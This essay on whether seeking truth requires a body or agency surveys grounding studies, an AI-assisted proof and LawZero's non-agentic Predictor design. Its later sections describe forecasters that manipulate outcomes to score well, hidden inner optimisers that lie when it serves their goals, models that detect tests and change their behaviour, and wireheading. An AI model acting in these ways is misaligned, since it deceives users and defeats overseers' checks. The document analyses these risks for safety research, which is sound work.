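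Training on Dutch ratings also helped with English words, raising the correlation to 0.58. Although the Dutch ratings covered only the senses, the correlation for movement alone rose from 0.11 to 0.35. The model still couldn't smell or move anything, but it had learned from people who could, so much of what it had lacked was information that others could give it.

Newer models show a different kind of gap, in what they associate with abstract nouns. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to list whatever came to mind for 293 such nouns. A person who thinks about art might mention a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. The models gave more word associations than people do and fewer emotions and inner states. The researchers sorted the answers into four kinds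 and compared how often each noun prompted each kind. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, compared with about 0.97 between groups of people, and larger models were not reliably better.

When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked the models to rate words on scales such as emotion and touch, the best model scored 0.76, compared with 0.89 for people, and larger models did better. The ratings are more relevant to truth than the lists, because it isn't a mistake to associate art with creativity, but it is a mistake to think that people experience flowers mainly by hearing them. The models get most of this right when asked, even if it isn't what they produce first when they write freely.

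### A walker made of dots

Researchers at UCLA, the University of Southern California and Google DeepMind, including Damasio, make a more direct argument for bodies. In *Embodiment in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues (2025) distinguish external embodiment, which is interaction with the physical world, from internal embodiment, which is keeping track of one's own internal states, such as hunger and body temperature. *Neuron* published the paper in April 2026.

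The researchers showed several models a picture of about a dozen dots marking the joints of a human figure. Gemini 2.0 labelled the dots a constellation. Some later models identified a person, but even Gemini 2.5 Pro failed when the researchers rotated the picture by 20 degrees.

That was a single still image. Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, on dot figures made from recordings of real movement. In 158 of them, one person did something such as boxing or mopping a floor, and the model had to pick the right action or intention from three options. The models got between 29 and 46 per cent right. Guessing would average 33 per cent and, with 158 questions, would usually score between 26 and 41, a range that includes nine of their twelve scores. People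 scored 93 per cent, although only two took the test.

Each model received only eight consecutive low-resolution frames of the figures (128 by 128 pixels). At 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second of movement, which is little time to recognize an action such as mopping a floor. Millière and Buckner note that psychologists often attribute people's failures to limits such as attention or memory rather than to a lack of the underlying ability. The same caution applies to models with such limited input.

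Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the dot test on late-2026 models, but other tests show related weaknesses. *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026) covers 27 models, seven of which also answered control questions about whether they had recognised what they needed to see. Six of the seven got 70.5 to 86 per cent of these right, at least 32 percentage points more than on the corresponding main questions. The stronger models often saw what mattered but drew the wrong conclusion, for example about where a golf ball had ended up relative to a person.

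A press release about the *Neuron* paper, UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, attributes people's success with dot figures to a lifetime of bodily experience. But it also says that even newborns, who have never walked, can recognise the figures. Newborns' ability seems to come mainly from evolution, which suggests that a designer could also build or train it into a software agent.

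Having a working body seems to help a little. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* reports that people born without arms had no particular trouble with ordinary videos of arm movements, but with dot figures they were less accurate at recognising arm movements than leg movements. *Embodying functionally relevant action sounds in patients with spinal cord injury* reports that people with these injuries are also less sensitive to the movement of dot figures, although they recognise the sounds of leg movements as well as anyone else. These losses in a difficult perceptual task are some evidence that moving one's own limbs helps in recognising other people's movements, but they are far from explaining why a model would see a constellation.

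### A proof and a batch of proteins

The clearest case of a truth reached without a body is in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that he found it with Claude, the company's AI. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) states that the proof was 17 million lines of Lean. The communities certified it as correct on 21 November, after several independent checks.

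Reading that proof at one line every ten seconds, day and night, would take a person more than five years. Nobody could have checked every line by intuition, but Lean could check every step. The proof is so long that Claude must have repaired or discarded most of the failed steps itself. Vervaeke argues that a system must care about the truth before it will correct itself. When the check is this exact, self-correction evidently doesn't depend on having a body that an error could injure.

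A defender might reply that mathematics originally came from bodies. George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build mathematical ideas out of physical experiences such as collecting objects and moving along a path. Claude learned from what people had written, so it may have picked up concepts that came from those experiences. But no human had found the proof before. If concepts learned from human writing are enough to settle a question that mathematicians had failed to settle for more than 160 years, a system doesn't need a body of its own to make mathematical discoveries.

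Outside mathematics, seeking the truth requires someone to observe the world. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* that its general-purpose models could reason and write code to design new proteins that would bind to chosen targets. OpenAI said that specialised biology models helped to supply the sequences and choose candidates, and that proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to five targets in laboratory tests. About 11 per cent of the designs bound to their targets, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), which summarises a news report in *Nature*.

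The models could not have established by reasoning alone which designs those were. People and machines had to make the proteins and measure whether they bound, so in this sense the discovery did depend on their bodies. Human theorists depend on others in the same way. Einstein predicted how much the Sun would bend starlight, and other people travelled to photograph the 1919 eclipse to test his prediction.

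But although the models relied on people's hands and instruments, they didn't rely on those people having bodily needs. Whether a protein binds doesn't depend on whether the technician is hungry, and experimenters often hide from themselves which sample is which so that their hopes can't influence the reading. An automated laboratory that carried out a software agent's instructions and sent back the results would work just as well. The agent would then have sensors and motors, which is a kind of embodiment, but it wouldn't need a body that it must keep alive.

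### What could count as evidence of caring

None of these discoveries shows that the model cared about being right. Claude could have helped prove the Riemann hypothesis for a reward, just as the first detective solves crimes for the bonus. So experiments on whether a system can find the truth cannot settle whether it needs a body to care about the truth.

Having a living body with needs is not enough to make someone care about truth, since Frankfurt's bullshitters all have one. Only evidence from machines can help determine whether such a body is necessary, because every person who cares about truth also has one.

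Kadambi and colleagues propose tests of internal embodiment. In one, a model's energy would run down, and it would have to rest or look for food even when this interfered with its task. In another, it would share an environment with other agents, and researchers would check whether it helped one in distress. A system could pass both without any concern for the truth. Some of Yoshida and Man's simulated agents behaved in much the same ways, and none had to care whether a belief was correct.

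Marco Iacoboni, one of the group's senior authors, says in UCLA Health's release that a system without internal costs has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident errors. The remedy proposed in the release is a set of lasting internal signals that track states such as uncertainty and confidence and influence what the system does. *Why AI needs a "body" to truly understand the world* (McNulty, 2026) reports that the researchers do not think this requires copying human biology. A program could have all these signals, so on this proposal a software agent need not lack anything that a body would supply.

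The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), doubts that understanding requires senses or a body, and suggests giving AI systems virtual bodies in simulated worlds. Those bodies would also be software, so anyone who accepts them as good enough has given up the claim that a software agent can't care.

A more relevant test would copy the situation that separated the two detectives. Suppose an AI research agent has delivered a report, received its reward and moved on to another job. It then finds a document suggesting that the report was wrong. Reopening the question would use part of its search budget for the new job, and nothing in its training or instructions rewards it for doing so. If error matters to the agent, it should reopen the question anyway, at least when the error is serious and doing so would use little of the budget.

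Researchers could give this test to three versions of the same agent. The first would have to maintain a simulated energy supply, and its abilities would get worse as the supply ran down. The second would have no such supply, but its developers would have trained it to value accuracy on other kinds of task. The third would have neither the supply nor the training. If only the first version went back to its old report, that would support the body claim. Yoshida and Man's results suggest that it would not go back, since their agents ignored whatever did not affect their own drive, and an old report doesn't affect an energy supply.

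Passing the test once would not be enough, because a model trained on many stories about conscientious detectives could imitate one. Millière and Buckner explain that a test that works for people may mislead when given to a model, because it relies on assumptions about what produces the behaviour in people, and these may not hold for the model. GPT-3, for example, did about as well as nine-year-olds on standard stories about characters with false beliefs, but its performance dropped sharply when another researcher made small changes to the stories that should not have affected the answers.

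So the researchers would have to vary the circumstances widely, including cases where the error is harmless and cases where it makes the agent's developers look good. They could also look inside the model for a state that registers the error, and suppress it. If the agent then stopped correcting its mistakes in all these circumstances, that one state would be driving the corrections, and error would matter to the system in a fairly strong sense. If suppressing the state affected the corrections in only one kind of case, the agent would probably be relying on a collection of separate habits. Nobody has yet found such a state for truth in general. When Ying and colleagues pushed a small Llama model along its general truth direction, its answers did not improve.

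Barandiaran and Almendros could argue that even a perfect result would be irrelevant, because the agent's concern for accuracy would have come from its developers. But the second detective's shame probably came from her parents and teachers, and it is no less hers for that. Barandiaran and Almendros would have to reply that she could make the lesson her own because she was already a living thing for which events could go well or badly.

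To test whether having a body leads a system to care about the truth, engineers would have to build a machine that produces and repairs itself. If it began to correct errors that didn't affect its survival, without having been trained to be accurate, that would be strong support for the claim. If it kept its supplies full but ignored its old mistakes, self-production would not be enough. Even the first result would not prove that a body is necessary, since an agent without one might come to care about the truth in some other way.

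## Whether a strong predictor can stay free of goals

LawZero's approach depends on a system being able to become extremely good at prediction without acquiring goals. If every sufficiently good predictor turned into an agent, no one could build a very accurate system without also building an agent. The claim that seeking the truth requires agency would then hold in practice, even if it failed in principle.

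### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Suppose a newspaper's AI system forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and savers read the forecast. If it announces a high risk, many of them withdraw their money and a run becomes 95 per cent likely. If it announces a low risk, a run is 20 per cent likely. "95 per cent" and "20 per cent" are therefore both accurate once the newspaper has printed them. But under the logarithmic rule, the expected loss from the first is

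−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 = 0.20,

while the expected loss from the second is 0.50. A system that picked its forecast for the best expected score would announce 95 per cent and cause the run. It would need no grudge against the bank, since a near-certain event is simply easier to predict well.

The example simplifies one from Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. A performative prediction is one that affects what it predicts. In their version, the chance of a run depends smoothly on the announced probability *p*:

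*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5(*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9).

An announcement of 10, 60 or 90 per cent would be exactly right, but under the logarithmic rule the system scores best by announcing about 97 per cent, which makes a run about 94 per cent likely. The exaggeration frightens more savers and so makes the outcome more predictable, and this gain outweighs the penalty for being slightly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate.

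A better scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no questions, they show that a scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accuracy as one likes. But such rules make precision far more valuable at some probabilities than at others, and when several forecasts would be accurate, the system would still prefer the highest or the lowest. With three or more possible outcomes, no rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) also constructs rules that discourage manipulation on yes-or-no questions.

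All this concerns a system that chooses its forecasts for their expected score, and learning from old records doesn't obviously produce one. Last year's bank runs stay the same whatever the system predicts. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways it could happen anyway:

- The system may search through possible forecasts and pick the one with the best expected score, either because its designers built it that way or because it learned to.
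- Something other than the training algorithm may select for influence, such as competition between firms.
- A system trained only on history may carry on maximising its score in a setting where it knows that its forecasts matter.
- Developers may some day build powerful models by a method other than gradual adjustment of the weights.

LawZero's rule of consequence invariance applies only to developers, so their customers will keep paying for the forecaster whose predictions come true.

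A forecaster can also cause a run without any incentive to do so. If developers repeatedly retrain one to report how often runs followed its last announcement, then under the formula above, a forecaster that starts at 65 per cent will drift up to 90, and one that starts at 55 will drift down to 10. Savers may be no better off, but Oesterheld and colleagues regard this kind of training as safer because the system ends up accurate and its final forecast depends on its starting point rather than on a preference.

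### Asking what would happen if

LawZero's remedy is to ask only conditional questions during training. Fornasiere and colleagues propose that developers ask how likely a bank run would be if the system announced a 20 per cent chance of one, then 50, then 95, even though it might actually announce a different figure. The answers describe how savers would respond to each announcement, and no answer scores better by changing what savers do.

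Conditional questions can themselves create an incentive to lie if somebody acts on the answers and scores them afterwards. Hudson's example can be set in a hospital, where treatment A cures 50 per cent of patients and treatment B cures 25 per cent. The hospital asks a predictor about both, uses the one with the better forecast, and scores the predictor on the result. If the predictor is honest, the hospital uses A and the expected score is ln 0.5, or −0.69. If it falsely forecasts that A will cure only 20 per cent, the hospital uses B and the expected score is −0.56. The lie improves the expected score because B's result is easier to predict, and it goes undetected because nobody tries A.

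Hudson makes two predictors compete by subtracting each one's score from the other's. A predictor now gains nothing by getting the hospital to use B, because its rival's score rises too. If the hospital also uses the more optimistic of the two forecasts for each treatment, a predictor that gives a falsely low forecast for A while its rival is honest fails to change the decision and loses 0.22. Hudson proves that the hospital will then choose the better treatment, assuming both predictors know the true probabilities. In small simulations, this kind of training also removed manipulation that models had already learned.

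LawZero's Predictor would avoid the hospital problem in another way, because its training score never depends on which treatment somebody later uses. But that makes its conditional answers hard to check. The newspaper prints only one forecast, so nobody sees what savers would have done after a different one. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurately evaluating such questions an open problem. Bengio and colleagues suggest staging toy situations in which a forecast affects the result and adding records of them to the training data. They also require that future events follow causal mechanisms that already operated in the past. This requirement is reasonable for physics, but a panic set off by an AI system that everyone trusts may have no close precedent.

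Even perfect accuracy would leave a choice between 20 and 95 per cent, because either forecast would be correct once given. Fornasiere and colleagues mention choosing blindly, for instance by taking the least certain forecast, which here is 20 per cent. But if the two forecasts had been 5 and 50 per cent, the same rule would have picked 50 and made a run ten times as likely. Bengio and colleagues would let the Scaffold, the ordinary code around the Predictor, select the forecast with the lower predicted harm. That rule is still a preference about outcomes, but people wrote it and can inspect it.

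This seems the right reply to the bank-run problem for the Predictor. It also implies that the system as a whole can't be neutral, because someone or something has to choose which consistent forecast to print. Printing nothing is also a choice, and it might alarm savers who expected a forecast.

### Whether feedback about truth can rule out an agent

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, thinks beliefs are a kind of decision whenever something in the world can observe and react to them. In online discussions, he has also argued that feedback about what is true and false cannot by itself rule out a hypothesis that is an agent.

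The argument is roughly that training selects among ways of predicting by how accurate they are. If the range of possibilities is wide enough, it includes programs with goals of their own, which predict accurately because this keeps them in use. Suppose one program for forecasting bank runs always reports what the evidence supports, and another does so only until a forecast could advance its goals. Both get the same score on the historical records, like the two weather models in Friedl and colleagues' example, so further testing on those records can't distinguish them.

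Another participant in the discussion replied that the predictive part of an AI system need not be able to run arbitrary programs. It could be as limited as a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them, and any agency would then come from the rest of the system. This reply doesn't help LawZero much, because its Predictor is a large neural network and the theories it weighs include every causal theory that can be written as a program.

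Bengio and colleagues take up this worry in the part of their paper devoted to objections, where they call the hidden agent an inner optimiser. They don't claim that one could never arise. Their answer is that it could do serious harm only by getting many of the guardrail's questions wrong in a coordinated way, and that their theorem covers such patterns of error whatever produces them. Several features of the design are meant to help:

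- The Predictor keeps no memory from one question to the next, so a hidden agent could not simply store a plan and continue it later.
- Training has to include a fair share of the questions about harm that the guardrail will ask.
- If the evidence itself pointed to a malicious agent behind the data, an honest Predictor would raise its estimates of harm, and the guardrail would block more answers.

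They also expect the Explainer, which proposes the reasons behind each answer, to reveal a hidden goal if the network can express it in words. A plausible rationale that didn't support its conclusion would break the rules of probability somewhere, and training would penalise it. They admit that this doesn't cover a planner hidden in the weights that gives coherent explanations and distorts only the answers that matter for safety.

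That is close to the program Demski describes. Its errors would all come from one disposition, to answer honestly unless lying served its goals, so they would not be independent accidents. Questions about harm would expose such a program in training only if it couldn't tell them from questions asked in real use, and Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that current models can detect tests and adjust their behaviour. But those models learned from imitating people and from rewards for outcomes, which LawZero's method is designed to avoid. So Demski's argument shows that accurate feedback doesn't rule out such an agent, but not that training is likely to produce one. The theorem doesn't settle how likely that is either.

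Bengio and colleagues also give an argument for readers who doubt the assumption about training. In the limit of unlimited computing power, which real networks do not reach, a predictor would match its target exactly. Every answer would then equal the posterior, leaving a hidden agent no room to distort anything. They note that the predictor would therefore be safe, provided the posterior is itself a safe guide.

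### The part of an agent that must not be tampered with

Another of Demski's arguments gives LawZero some support. A robot might learn which routes lead to its charger and plan its day from those estimates. If the planning part could edit the estimates, it could make any plan look successful by marking every route as excellent, and the robot would end up stranded. AI researchers call this kind of shortcut wireheading. Demski concludes that a capable agent seems to need a part that learns to be accurate and that the rest of the agent can't freely manipulate.

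The protected part would be short-sighted, correcting each estimate in light of what happened without planning ahead to make itself look accurate. Demski describes the result as an agent on top of machinery that isn't an agent. People may work roughly this way, since they can't fully choose what to believe.

If this is right, one part of a system can pursue goals while another predicts accurately without them, and agents themselves rely on something like a disinterested predictor. But the predictor may not work as well alone, because the robot's planner decides which routes to try and so supplies the evidence from which the protected part learns. The planner can also bias the estimates indirectly by avoiding certain evidence, just as someone who never opens letters from the bank can stay cheerful about their savings without choosing what to believe. Demski thinks very capable agents will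 also need to choose how they reason, which would give the planner more ways to bias the result.

Demski would call a system purely epistemic if no part of it optimised for anything except accuracy. The system must improve its accuracy by fitting its predictions to the world, never by changing the world to fit its predictions, so training must ignore what the predictions cause. This is very nearly consequence invariance. Demski doesn't endorse building such a system, though, because if people trusted it, it could unintentionally make a harmful forecast that fulfils itself. Demski would prefer a system that tells its users when several different forecasts would each come true if it made them, leaves important choices to them, and takes some responsibility for the rest. LawZero gives that responsibility to the Scaffold. The two positions differ mainly over which part of the system should be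 responsible.

### Choosing what to compute

The writer Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that a system which only answers questions will answer them less well than an agent would. Prediction involves choices at every level: which parts of the input to examine closely, how long to keep computing, what to store in memory and look up again, which examples to learn from, and what new data to ask for. A system that learns to make these choices well will outperform one that can't make them, and the methods for learning them are the same ones used to train agents to act.

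Choosing which tests to run can greatly reduce the number needed. Suppose a metal part fails above some unknown temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees, and an engineer wants to find that temperature to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures would take about a thousand tests. Always testing the middle of the remaining range takes only ten, because each test halves the range and 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Gwern adds that records of human activity lack data where it is most needed. Experts avoid the most disastrous mistakes, so a model that learns only from what experts did has no examples of those mistakes.

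Gwern also gives a short proof that an agent never does worse than a tool. The agent can always decide not to act, in which case it does as well as the tool, and it does better when acting helps. Like Good's theorem about free evidence, the proof ignores the resources required. An agent needs enough data to learn when acting is useless, and Gwern concedes that reinforcement learning is a terrible way to learn complex things from scratch. Others reply that most of a modern system's intelligence comes from predicting fixed data, and that agency adds comparatively little.

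Even if Gwern is right about performance, whether the better predictor has worrying goals depends on what its choices are for. A network that learns to look twice at the blurred part of a photograph makes that choice to classify the photograph correctly, and it gains nothing from any change in the outside world. In an appendix, Bengio and colleagues respond to the objection that competitive systems must run experiments and use tools. They separate the part that acts, the Scaffold, from the part that must stay honest, the Predictor. The Predictor receives the results of the Scaffold's searches and simulations only as further information about the current question, after the program that labels sources has processed any new documents. The training data also contain records of earlier tool use, from which the Predictor can learn what a tool is likely to return.

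This works as long as looking something up leaves it unchanged. Gwern objects that there is no sharp line between an algorithm and its surroundings. In the bank example, a component rewarded for making forecasts more accurate might learn to telephone ten thousand savers and ask whether they plan to withdraw their money. The calls could start a run, which would make a forecast of a run accurate. LawZero's rule is that a search succeeds only by improving the current answer. That rule doesn't exclude such calls unless the permitted searches can't affect the outcome, as with reading an archive, or the measure of success ignores accuracy gained by affecting it.

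### Classifications and moves

LawZero says a chess engine has a goal because it prefers winning to losing. One critic on an AI forum objected that the same network could be a classifier that grades moves by quality, and that it becomes a player when somebody relabels its outputs as "moves", with no change inside the network. A language model can likewise be described as only predicting the next token, even while it is booking a flight. If agency depends on the label, calling a system a predictor does not make it safer.

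A defender of the proposal replied that a powerful agent and an oracle, a system that only answers questions, select their outputs differently. The agent is worrying because its outputs are selected to bring about some result, even against people's efforts to prevent it, so those outputs have to change when people plan to respond differently. An oracle selects its answers by a criterion such as truth, regardless of what anybody will do with them.

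We can turn this reply into a test. Suppose the person at the chessboard always plays the move that the program ranks second. A program trying to win would rank the best move second so that the person would play it. A program that only grades moves would still rank the best move first, and the person would lose more games. The two programs could be indistinguishable until somebody used the list differently, so the label matters less than the critic suggests. The test has a common weakness, which is that a program that detected it might rank moves as if it were only grading them.

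The defender explicitly set aside self-fulfilling forecasts, which was necessary because the reply assumes that the truth doesn't depend on how people respond to the answer. When savers react to a forecast of a bank run, their reaction changes the probability of a run. The reply is convincing for questions about chess moves, old murders and the melting point of an alloy. For bank runs, elections and share prices, it also needs LawZero's conditional questions and an openly chosen rule for deciding between consistent answers.

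The defender also thought that agency comes in degrees, which depend on training. A system rewarded for a company's share price over several years, and acting many times a second, would almost certainly become a powerful agent if it became competent at all. Reinforcement learning on today's language models should produce less agency, because the tasks are shorter and the contact with the world is looser. Training that scores each answer directly, without waiting to see what it causes, should produce the least. The critic largely accepted this but doubted that the safeguards would survive superhuman ability. Another commenter pointed out that training with less agency may be less efficient. Developers would then need a bigger model to reach the same ability, and the extra size might bring back some of the agency they had avoided, though nobody has measured the net effect.

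I would put more weight on the scale than on either side's sharper claims.

 It implies that prediction alone exerts little pressure towards goals, and that the pressure grows as training depends more on results in the world.

### Turning answers into plans

A predictor without goals can still do the thinking for an agent. Demski points out that a user only has to ask the right question, such as "Given that I control this bank a year from now, what did I do today?" The answer is only a conditional prediction, but anyone who follows it is carrying out a plan that the system found.

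Fornasiere and colleagues want to restrict such questions. The public could ask only about facts, not about how agents would behave. A user could not, for example, ask what an expert chemist would do in the user's position to make an illegal drug. Another copy of the system would filter out these questions and any others likely to lead to serious harm. The restriction would also exclude much of what people want from an adviser.

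*Tools want to become agents* adds that the best plan may involve the system itself. If someone asks a very capable tool how to reach a goal with the resources they have, the tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most effective. The accurate answer could therefore be to let the tool act on its own. It could give this answer without wanting to act, just as a route planner can recommend the motorway without wanting the driver to take it.

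Customers have reasons to follow that advice. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of high-speed trading. If human approval takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the firm's speed, and a rival that removes the human can go much faster. The same pressure applies wherever speed is valuable and mistakes do little harm. It is weaker where a mistake could do serious harm or the law requires a person to approve each decision, so a predictor without goals has the best chance of staying in use there.
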